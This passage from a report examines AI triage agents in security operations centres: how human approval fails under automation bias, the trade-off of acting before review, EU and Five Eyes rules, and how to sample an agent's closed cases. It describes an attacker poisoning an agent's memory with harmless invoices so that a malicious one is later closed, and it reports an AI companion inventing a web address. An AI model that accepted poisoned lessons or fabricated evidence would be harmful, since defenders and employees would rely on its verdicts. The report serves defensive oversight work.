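If an agent sends 120 approval requests during an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes six minutes, one analyst would need 12 hours to check them all. The analyst can let requests wait, which gives attackers time, or check them less carefully. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) also raises the problem of scale, reporting that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousand and that keeping a person in the loop isn't always the recommended safeguard.

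Even an analyst with enough time may defer to the agent because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. Experiments on SOC analysts who approve an agent's containment requests are hard to find, so the clearest numbers come from other fields.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 50.

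| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group classified fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. This is worrying for a SOC that assigns approvals to its most junior analysts.

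Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task and gave half of the students an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

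Neither experiment shows how often an analyst would approve a wrongful suspension. Students have less at stake than professionals. A radiologist can see the whole image, while an analyst may see only the agent's summary. But the experiments make it unsafe to assume that a human approver will catch most errors.

A company can measure how often its analysts catch wrong requests by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong one, with a safeguard that stops the action from taking effect. On its test data, SENTINEL-RL had a precision of 0.91, meaning that about nine in every 100 attacks it reported weren't real. If an agent with that precision proposed 100 containments and analysts caught 40% of the wrong ones, analysts would still approve five or six that affected innocent users or machines.

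Sending fewer requests is probably the best remedy, because it leaves time for the ones that matter. The company could also ask analysts to record their own verdict before they see the agent's.

### Acting first and reviewing soon after

Supporters of automation reasonably argue that if staff can reverse an action, the agent doesn't have to wait for approval, which can be slow. It can act immediately, and a person can review the action soon afterwards. This delays an attacker, and an employee blocked by mistake loses access only briefly.

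A simple calculation shows when this works. Let p be the chance that the attack is real and a the damage it does per minute until somebody contains it. Let D be the number of minutes until a person is available, either to approve the action or to review it. A wrongful action does some harm H at once and further harm h for every minute until someone reverses it. Acting first is better if:

```
p·a·D  >  (1 − p)·(H + h·D)
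```

The left side is the expected loss from waiting for approval, and the right side is the expected loss from acting on a false alarm.

If a wrongful action does no immediate harm, H is zero and D cancels out, leaving p·a > (1 − p)·h. Suppose an attacker does 10 units of damage a minute through a stolen account, and a wrongful suspension does 2. The agent should then act first whenever the chance of a real attack is above one in six. A faster reviewer reduces the expected harm of either choice but doesn't change which one is better.

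The finance employee's lockout is a little different because it did almost no harm for hours, until a payment was due. The suspension could have been a reasonable precaution if someone had reviewed it before the deadline. For this kind of action, the company should set the review time according to when the lockout will start to cause harm.

Now suppose an agent shuts off the network segment that carries alarms from a hospital's bedside monitors. Staff can reconnect the segment in ten minutes, but they can't recover an alarm that was missed while it was off. With the invented values p = 0.9, a = 10, h = 50 and H = 5,000, acting first is better only if a person would take more than 125 minutes to respond. If an on-call approver answers within ten minutes, the agent should wait, even though the attack is probably real.

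These sums are based on attacks doing steady damage and reviewers judging correctly. Ransomware that can encrypt a whole segment within a minute would strengthen the case for acting before review. In the hospital, a milder action may be better, such as cutting the segment's internet connection while local alarms keep working.

Analysts must also be able to reverse the agent's actions in practice. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require the agent to produce a rollback script for every action it proposes, which an analyst can run with one click. They also test proposed actions on a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as quarantining the only working DNS server, the machine that translates website names into network addresses. An analyst can't run the script if the agent has suspended their account, so the company needs an emergency account that the agent can't control.

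### What the official advice asks for

The most detailed government advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies, announced it on 1 May.

The agencies recommend all three forms of oversight: live monitoring and interruption while an agent works, mandatory approval at decision points, and auditing and reversibility afterwards. An agent should not carry out high-impact actions without prior human approval. The system's designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, because an agent could mistake a high-impact action for a routine one. Requests to delete logs should also wait for human approval.

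Their section on accountability risks explains why each form can fail:

- Agents may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents or pass work along a chain that operators can't fully see. A person who approves the original task may not know what else it involves.
- Agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and their tools may operate outside the monitored area. This undermines live supervision.
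- Long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, much of them repetitive or loosely structured. A reviewer may have every record and still struggle to find the one that matters.
- The same prompt can lead to different actions, which limits what a reviewer can learn from a replay.

In the agencies' example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong. Different agents handled planning, retrieval and execution, and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies recommend keeping unified logs of the exchanges between agents and clearly assigning responsibility for errors.

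They also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out `soc-agent-07`, since suspending someone who approves payments is both risky and sensitive. It would arguably rule out phishing triage too, because that involves reading employees' mail.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more encouraging in a 24 July notice responding to OpenAI's test in which AI models broke into Hugging Face. It expects agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders. It advises organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand an agent's autonomy as their confidence in it grows. It also says they should set approval points for higher-risk activities and be able to halt an agent, audit its actions and reverse them where necessary.

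The two documents are consistent if "low-risk" describes where an organisation should start. On that reading, a company could let an agent suspend ordinary accounts at night after a period in which the agent only recommended suspensions. Both documents are advice, so ignoring them carries no penalty in itself, though a court or regulator might still ask why a company had departed from them.

### Binding duties in the European Union

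Some EU rules on oversight and records are already in force, but the ones written specifically for AI are not.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by solely automated means | 25 May 2018 |
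| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial entities | 17 January 2025 |
| Five Eyes guidance and the Australian notice | Nobody | Advice only |

#### What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act bases most of its duties on risk, and the four articles in the table apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. A provider develops such a system or puts its name on it, and a deployer uses it.

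- **Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.
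- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so live supervision or later review could be enough for some actions. It doesn't require approval for every action. An overseer with no authority to stop the agent would not satisfy Article 26.

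Purview's 180-day default would be slightly too short for a high-risk system, because six calendar months always last at least 181 days.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In a 2026 amendment, the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. One reason was the lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026.

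If a provider lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model after that date without new obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Vendors update security agents often, so many agents may lose this exemption quickly, although the European Union doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change.

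#### Tools used solely for cybersecurity

Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as roads, water, electricity and some digital services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude tools used solely for cybersecurity from this category, such as a system that helps detect unauthorised access or one that identifies suspicious email addresses and stolen data. An agent that only triages alerts at a water company would therefore not be high-risk under this heading.

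The exclusion depends on what the provider intends the system to do. If a water company's agent also stopped pumps when it detected dangerous pressure, it would have a direct safety role and could be high-risk. The exclusion seems too broad if it covers an agent that shuts down network segments, since a wrong shutdown could disable safety equipment. In the draft, the category depends on whether the system directly protects physical integrity, which leaves out a security tool that could endanger people only by mistake.

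The exclusion also does not cover the rest of Annex III, so a security tool can still be high-risk because of another listed use. For a SOC, the most likely one is employment.

#### Agents that score employees

Some companies use agents to estimate which employees might steal data or break security rules. Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission interprets this to include AI intended only to monitor or only to evaluate, and gives employee risk profiling as an example of assessing behaviour. But the Commission excludes systems deployed "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets.

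An insider-risk agent could be high-risk or not, depending on how it is used. If it detects a mass download, blocks it and alerts only the security team, it probably just protects company assets. If it keeps a running score for each employee and sends the scores to managers or HR, it is probably high-risk. A company that buys an agent for the first purpose and later uses it for the second may take on a provider's duties under Article 25, because it has changed the system's intended purpose.

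A company can't avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human approval step because, according to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change the area or purpose for which a system is intended. Dividing the work between agents doesn't avoid it either. If one agent scores employees and another restricts their accounts, the draft treats them as a single system when they serve a high-risk purpose together. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the law firm Cuatrecasas points out that a listed system that profiles people can't use this exemption.

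Whether a technical action is a security measure or an employment decision can also depend on the setting. The European Commission notes that an AI system that permanently suspends a platform worker's account takes away that person's access to work, and that long or frequent suspensions can have similar effects. The finance employee's lockout lasted less than seven hours and served only to protect the company, so it probably falls outside the employment category.

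If an insider-risk agent is high-risk, Article 26 will also require an employer to tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and may still change them. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. That version will interpret the Act but will not itself be law.

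#### GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions about identifiable people, whether or not the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

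The 02:14 suspension was solely automated, since nobody was involved until morning. A lockout of a few hours probably isn't significant enough for Article 22, though one that led to somebody losing pay or their job could be. A review the next day may correct the lockout, but the original decision was still solely automated.

Token approval may not count as human oversight. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that humans had little more than a symbolic role in Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. An analyst who approves every request without opening the evidence would have a similar role.

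Risk scores can count as decisions too. In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an insider-risk score could fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if HR relied heavily on it when dismissing someone, even if a manager signed the dismissal letter.

The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that these were still under negotiation after the AI Act amendments passed.

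#### DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial entities. It doesn't require a person to approve each containment action, but it makes the entity's management body ultimately responsible for managing its technology risks. Financial entities must record all technology-related incidents and identify and document their root causes. If a security agent wrongly shut down a network segment and interrupted a bank's services, the bank would probably have to investigate the agent's role.

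More detailed rules under DORA require financial entities to log events such as access control and identity management, protect the logs against tampering and deletion, and synchronise their clocks. They must also limit shared accounts as far as possible and ensure that users can be identified for their actions at all times. A bank whose agent shared `svc-automation` with its playbooks and a clean-up script would find that arrangement hard to reconcile with these rules.

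## How the analyst's job changes from triage to policy and exceptions

When an agent takes over first-line triage, analysts go from judging most alerts one at a time to deciding in advance how the agent should treat whole classes of alerts. They also handle the cases the agent can't settle.

### A shift before and after the agent

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes manual triage in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked as tier 1 analysts. For a typical alert, an analyst looked up an outside address in reputation services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, then used two more systems to find the machine's name and owner. Analysts spent much of the shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small part of the time judging whether an alert was a real attack.

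The table compares two eight-hour shifts. The numbers are invented, though 15 minutes per alert is within the range analysts in that SOC estimated.

| Task | Before the agent | After the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Triage from the queue | 28 alerts, 420 minutes | None |
| Exceptions | Part of triage | 9 cases, 225 minutes |
| Checking the agent's closed cases | None | 18 cases, 90 minutes |
| Correcting the agent | None | 45 minutes |
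| Writing and reviewing its rules | None | 60 minutes |
| Handover and reports | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

An exception is a case that policy sends to a person because the agent isn't allowed to decide it or can't do so reliably. The finance employee's company could, for example, require a person to decide every suspension of a payment approver. The agent also can't decide reliably when data is missing. Banstola and colleagues built an AI "companion" that investigated alerts and drafted reports. On 12 of the 108 tickets they studied, its tools returned nothing and analysts had to identify the device, user or data by hand. Exceptions take longer than ordinary alerts because the agent has already handled the easy cases.

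The table has no row for withdrawing the agent's authority because this should be rare, but somebody on every shift has to be able to do it. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent lets a company reject one thing the agent has learned, switch off one type of alert, or pause the agent completely. Pausing it requires the Security Administrator role, so an analyst without that role who sees the agent closing alerts about real attacks at night has to wake someone who has it.

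### One rule, thousands of decisions

The companion marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule for detecting tunnels, which can make a private machine reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up tunnels on their own devices, but the companion had no tool that could provide this information.

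A rule telling the agent to close tunnel alerts from students' devices would save analysts from repeating the same judgement, but it would also close the alert when an intruder uses a tunnel on a student's laptop. Unlike an analyst's misjudgement of a single alert, a bad rule repeats the mistake for every attack that fits it. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells AI for SOCs, reports that organisations receive close to 1,000 alerts a day on average, although the median is about 100. At 1,000 a day, an agent following a rule that covers 5% of alerts would make 4,500 decisions in 90 days.

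A rule with that much reach needs a named author, who can explain what it was meant to cover, and a reviewer, who looks for attacks it would let through. An analyst interviewed in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) described the same principle for playbooks, which at least two people must approve before release. The rule also needs a version number so that, if it proves wrong, an investigator can find every alert the agent closed under it. It needs an expiry date because the facts behind it can change. The university might ban tunnels next year, for instance. When the rule expires, tunnel alerts should go back to a person until somebody renews the rule.

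Analysts in the university SOC were already doing a form of policy work. They could edit the companion's instructions, which set the order of its searches and when it should abandon a line of inquiry. They kept several named versions. When an analyst had written the instructions, the final report kept a median of 98.2% of the draft's text, compared with 69.8% under the original default. This shows that analysts preferred reports they had shaped, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were more accurate. Personal versions do little harm while an analyst reads every report, but an agent that closes alerts alone should work from one approved version. Otherwise, identical alerts could get different verdicts depending on whose instructions the agent was using.

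### How a correction becomes a lesson

Analysts can also change an agent's behaviour by correcting it. Microsoft's triage agent turns a correction into a lesson in these steps:

1. The analyst changes the agent's verdict on a reported email and writes a reason. If the analyst saves at this point, Microsoft keeps the feedback for auditing only.
2. To teach the agent, the analyst ticks a separate option and asks for an evaluation. The agent translates the feedback into a lesson and shows a preview. Basic checks test whether the feedback is relevant and whether it conflicts with earlier feedback.
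3. If the preview matches what the analyst meant, the analyst saves the lesson to the agent's memory.
4. When a similar email arrives, the agent uses the lesson as supporting evidence for its verdict.

An analyst can give feedback only once per alert. Analysts can teach the agent only about email and collaboration alerts, so it can't yet learn from a correction about a suspicious sign-in.

The feedback page links each entry to its original alert and incident, and marks it as "in use", "not in use" or "conflict". A rejected lesson stays on the page as "not in use", so an investigator can still read it. Only a Security Administrator can reject a lesson, although analysts in lower roles can add one.

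Microsoft's documentation doesn't describe a second approver or an expiry date for lessons. *Manage Security Copilot agents* recommends removing feedback that has become outdated or had unintended results, but somebody has to remember to check for it. A company can set a date to recheck each lesson and have a second analyst approve the preview.

### A lesson that lets a phishing email through

Suppose a supplier called Harbour starts sending invoices through file-sharing links. An employee reports one of these emails, and the agent calls it phishing. An analyst phones Harbour, confirms that the invoice is genuine and changes the verdict. The analyst enters this reason: "Suppliers send us invoices through file-sharing links, so these emails are legitimate." The preview shows a lesson with the same meaning. The lesson is relevant to the email and doesn't conflict with anything, so it could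 plausibly pass the checks. The analyst saves it on 3 February.

On 20 May, an attacker who has taken over a different supplier's mailbox sends four people in the finance department a link to a fake sign-in page, with the subject "Invoice for May". One of them reports it. The agent finds a known supplier, an invoice and a file-sharing link, applies the lesson and closes the alert as a false positive. Another recipient enters a password. According to Microsoft's launch post for the agent, *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), Defender uses the agent's analysis to find similar threats and propose fixes. After a wrong verdict, Defender may therefore also not propose deleting the other three copies.

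A narrower lesson, that Harbour sends invoices from one named address with links to one named site, would not have covered the May email. In its own examples, Microsoft likewise prefers a specific domain to a phrase such as "our authorized providers".

One of Microsoft's examples of bad feedback errs in the opposite direction by treating every mass internal email with an attachment as phishing. Analysts would soon notice that mistake because it would fill their queue. The invoice lesson is harder to notice because it shortens the queue, which looks like an improvement.

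An attacker might also create such a lesson deliberately. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) warns that memory lets attackers shape an AI system's behaviour gradually, so they don't have to succeed with a single prompt. For example, an attacker could send harmless invoices through file-sharing links until an analyst teaches the agent to accept them, then send a malicious one.

#### When the lesson no longer exists

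Suppose the company discovers the stolen password in August, after it has switched to another vendor and removed Microsoft's agent. The incident history still contains the May alert and may mention that feedback played a part, but removing the agent also removed the lesson's wording, the record of who wrote it and its link to the February email. The investigator might conclude that the model misread the email, when the error came from what an analyst had taught it. The company would also struggle to find other emails the lesson had affected.

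A team that removes the agent because of a serious mistake would destroy this evidence when it needs it. Pausing the agent would stop the mistakes and leave time to copy the feedback. Microsoft doesn't support managing feedback entries in bulk, so copying may be slow. A company with many lessons would do better to keep its own copy from the start.

### How many closed cases to check

If nobody looks at the alerts an agent has closed, a bad lesson can go on working for months. How large a random sample the company needs to check depends on how often the agent is wrong. If a share e of a large pool of closures is wrong and an analyst checks n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is:

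P = 1 − (1 − e)^n

With 0.5% of closures wrong, e is 0.005:

| Closures checked | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 598 | 95% |

The last row comes from solving 0.995^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.995, or about 597.7. At five minutes each, 598 checks take about 50 hours. Finding no errors in a sample of 50 offers little reassurance, because this would happen 78% of the time even if the agent had wrongly closed 50 of the month's 10,000 alerts.

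These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports Microsoft's own trial of its triage agent, which then had a different name. Bono planted errors by labelling real phishing emails harmless and adding a plausible justification. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. At those rates, a reviewer who sees the verdict would have to check about 1,100 closures for a 95% chance of finding an error, and one who doesn't would have to check about 720.

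Hiding the verdict also leads to more false alarms. Analysts without the agent mistook 35% of harmless emails for phishing, compared with 14% for analysts who saw its verdict. At the 35% rate, a sample of 720 would produce about 250 false alarms, so a second person would have to check whatever the first reviewer flags.

Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent judged harmless has little benefit, because they mostly agree with it. That is a good argument against having analysts recheck every such email with the agent's verdict in view. Checking a sample with the verdict hidden could still be worthwhile, since analysts working alone caught 83% of the planted errors.

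Participants in the trial learned that about 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. The 5% error rate is ten times the rate in the table, and at that rate a sample of 50 verdicts would have a 92% chance of containing at least one error. The agent may have improved since October 2025, but a company should measure the error rate on its own mail before choosing a sample size.

#### Looking where errors are likelier

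A risk-weighted sample takes more cases from groups where errors are more common or more harmful, such as closures that relied on a new lesson or involved people who approve payments. If 30 of the 50 wrong closures in a month fall within a risky group of 1,000, the error rate in that group is 3%. A sample of 100 closures from that group has about a 95% chance of including an error, compared with 39% for 100 from the whole pool.

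The other 20 errors are among the 9,000 closures outside the risky group, so a sample taken only from that group cannot include them. The people who define the group can include only the dangers they have thought of, and an attacker who works out the definition can stay outside it. The 3% also doesn't directly measure the agent's overall error rate. A company should therefore choose some checks at random from all closures. With 80 checks in the risky group and 20 across the whole pool, the chance that the sample includes an error is still above 91%.

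### Speed, accuracy and habits

The best evidence on speed comes from Bono's trial, in which 167 outside analysts each judged 25 emails reported by Microsoft employees. With the agent, they found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. Their F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 77% higher. About 83% of the speed gain came from not having to look at emails the agent had judged harmless.

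Those figures are based on the agent making no mistakes, as it made none on the original emails. When Bono assumed 80% accuracy and more phishing in the queue, the gain in speed fell to 3.1 times. The share of phishing emails found also did not differ significantly at 80% accuracy. The agent still saved a lot of time, but the evidence that it also catches more attacks depends on it being nearly perfect.

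Banstola and colleagues estimate that their companion saved its three heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. Two of them closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes. They had earlier estimated that the work took 10 to 20 minutes and about 15 minutes, respectively, by hand. The third took 20.6 minutes, longer than that analyst's manual estimate for routine tickets but within the estimate for complex ones. The savings estimate is rough because nobody timed the manual work and analysts chose which tickets to give the companion.

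Analysts in the same study kept at least some of the AI companion's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. On seven tickets, the companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The companion was clearly wrong on one of these, and the other six were judgement calls. On another ticket, the companion made up a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where it had come from.

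Analysts' earlier use of AI was more cautious. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at eSentire, a managed security provider, asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts mostly wanted help understanding computer commands or improving their writing. They asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4% of requests, according to SecurityBrief UK. But the model had no access to eSentire's systems and couldn't have investigated an alert itself, so the study is weak evidence that analysts will stay this cautious with agents that can.

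Analysts' habits may already be changing. By the last two weeks of the university study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026. One SOC manager told them that people who find an AI works well start to skip the review, and keep skipping it until the AI is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees described how SOCs' fears had changed by saying, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." That company already uses a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which are similar to the alert behind the 02:14 lockout.

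### What is happening to analysts' jobs

Surveys suggest that staffing is changing too, although most come from organisations with something to sell. The SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, found that 74% of security teams are changing their size or roles because of AI. According to SC Media (2026), in the same survey of more than 900 security leaders and HR staff, 32% reported reductions in entry-level security analyst roles and 39% reported no AI-related reductions. "Reductions" can include hiring freezes, so the 32% does not measure layoffs alone.

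Budgets probably explain some of this. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, reports in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) that economic uncertainty was still weighing on teams that year, though hiring freezes and layoffs had begun to level off.

Job advertisements for juniors are still growing, but more slowly than those for seniors. Cisco reports that postings with senior titles grew by 65% in the six months to March 2026, and those with junior titles by 5.9%. Over roughly the same period, 28.5% of security postings required AI skills, double the share a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*.

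The economic case for automation is easy to overstate. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the company TandemTrace, calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. The arithmetic is correct, but a SOC with that many alerts could also reduce them by switching off its noisiest detection rules.

### Better work, or less practice

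Vendors argue that analysts move to better work. In Microsoft's launch post, cristinadagamah writes that more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organisations, and that closing them automatically lets teams concentrate on the few that matter. An analyst in the university SOC agreed that the companion reduced time spent on "boring procedural tasks" and left more for analysis. In Crowley's survey, whose sponsors include the security company Horizon3.ai, 26% of respondents considered meaningful work the most effective way to keep SOC staff, compared with 14% for money. If agents remove the tedium, fewer analysts may leave. But checking closed cases can be tedious too, and none of these studies measured whether analysts stayed longer.

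Juniors learn to handle exceptions by first handling hundreds of ordinary alerts, and the worry is that if an agent handles all the routine alerts, new analysts will have no obvious way to get that experience. The SANS Institute notes that the shrinking roles are the ones where repetitive analysis has traditionally trained juniors. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, who feared that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Some practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought models most useful to juniors. Managers at the university SOC gave the companion only to experienced analysts, all of whom had worked there for at least six months.

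Thurner and colleagues' interviewees expected security analysts to lose skill after working with AI, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do. Bono's trial offers one hint that practice matters. Analysts with up to a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the phishing emails than others did, which Bono attributes to juniors triaging such emails every day. If that is right, an experienced analyst who stops doing triage may become worse at checking the agent's triage.

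Evidence from other fields is only an analogy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors who search for growths in the bowel. After they began using AI routinely, they found a growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. Critics point out that the patients examined before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly. In aviation, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The aviation result is more worrying for a SOC, because handling an exception is closer to diagnosing a failure than to flying by hand.

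Training can replace some of the lost practice. In *Toss If Perishable*, Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026) separate skills that fade when an analyst changes tools from skills that last, such as choosing which evidence to look for and connecting it. They ran five sessions in which 25 students investigated staged attacks without SOC tools or a playbook. In the first scenario, students had to ask a researcher for each piece of data and say why they wanted it. The students enjoyed the training and felt it would help their careers, but the study didn't test whether they later handled real alerts better.

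A SOC could also have junior analysts do the random checks. They would judge closed cases without seeing the agent's verdict, and a senior analyst would go through the disagreements with them. This would give the juniors practice on ordinary alerts and the company an independent check on its agent. At 20 cases a day, they would reach 598 in 30 working days.
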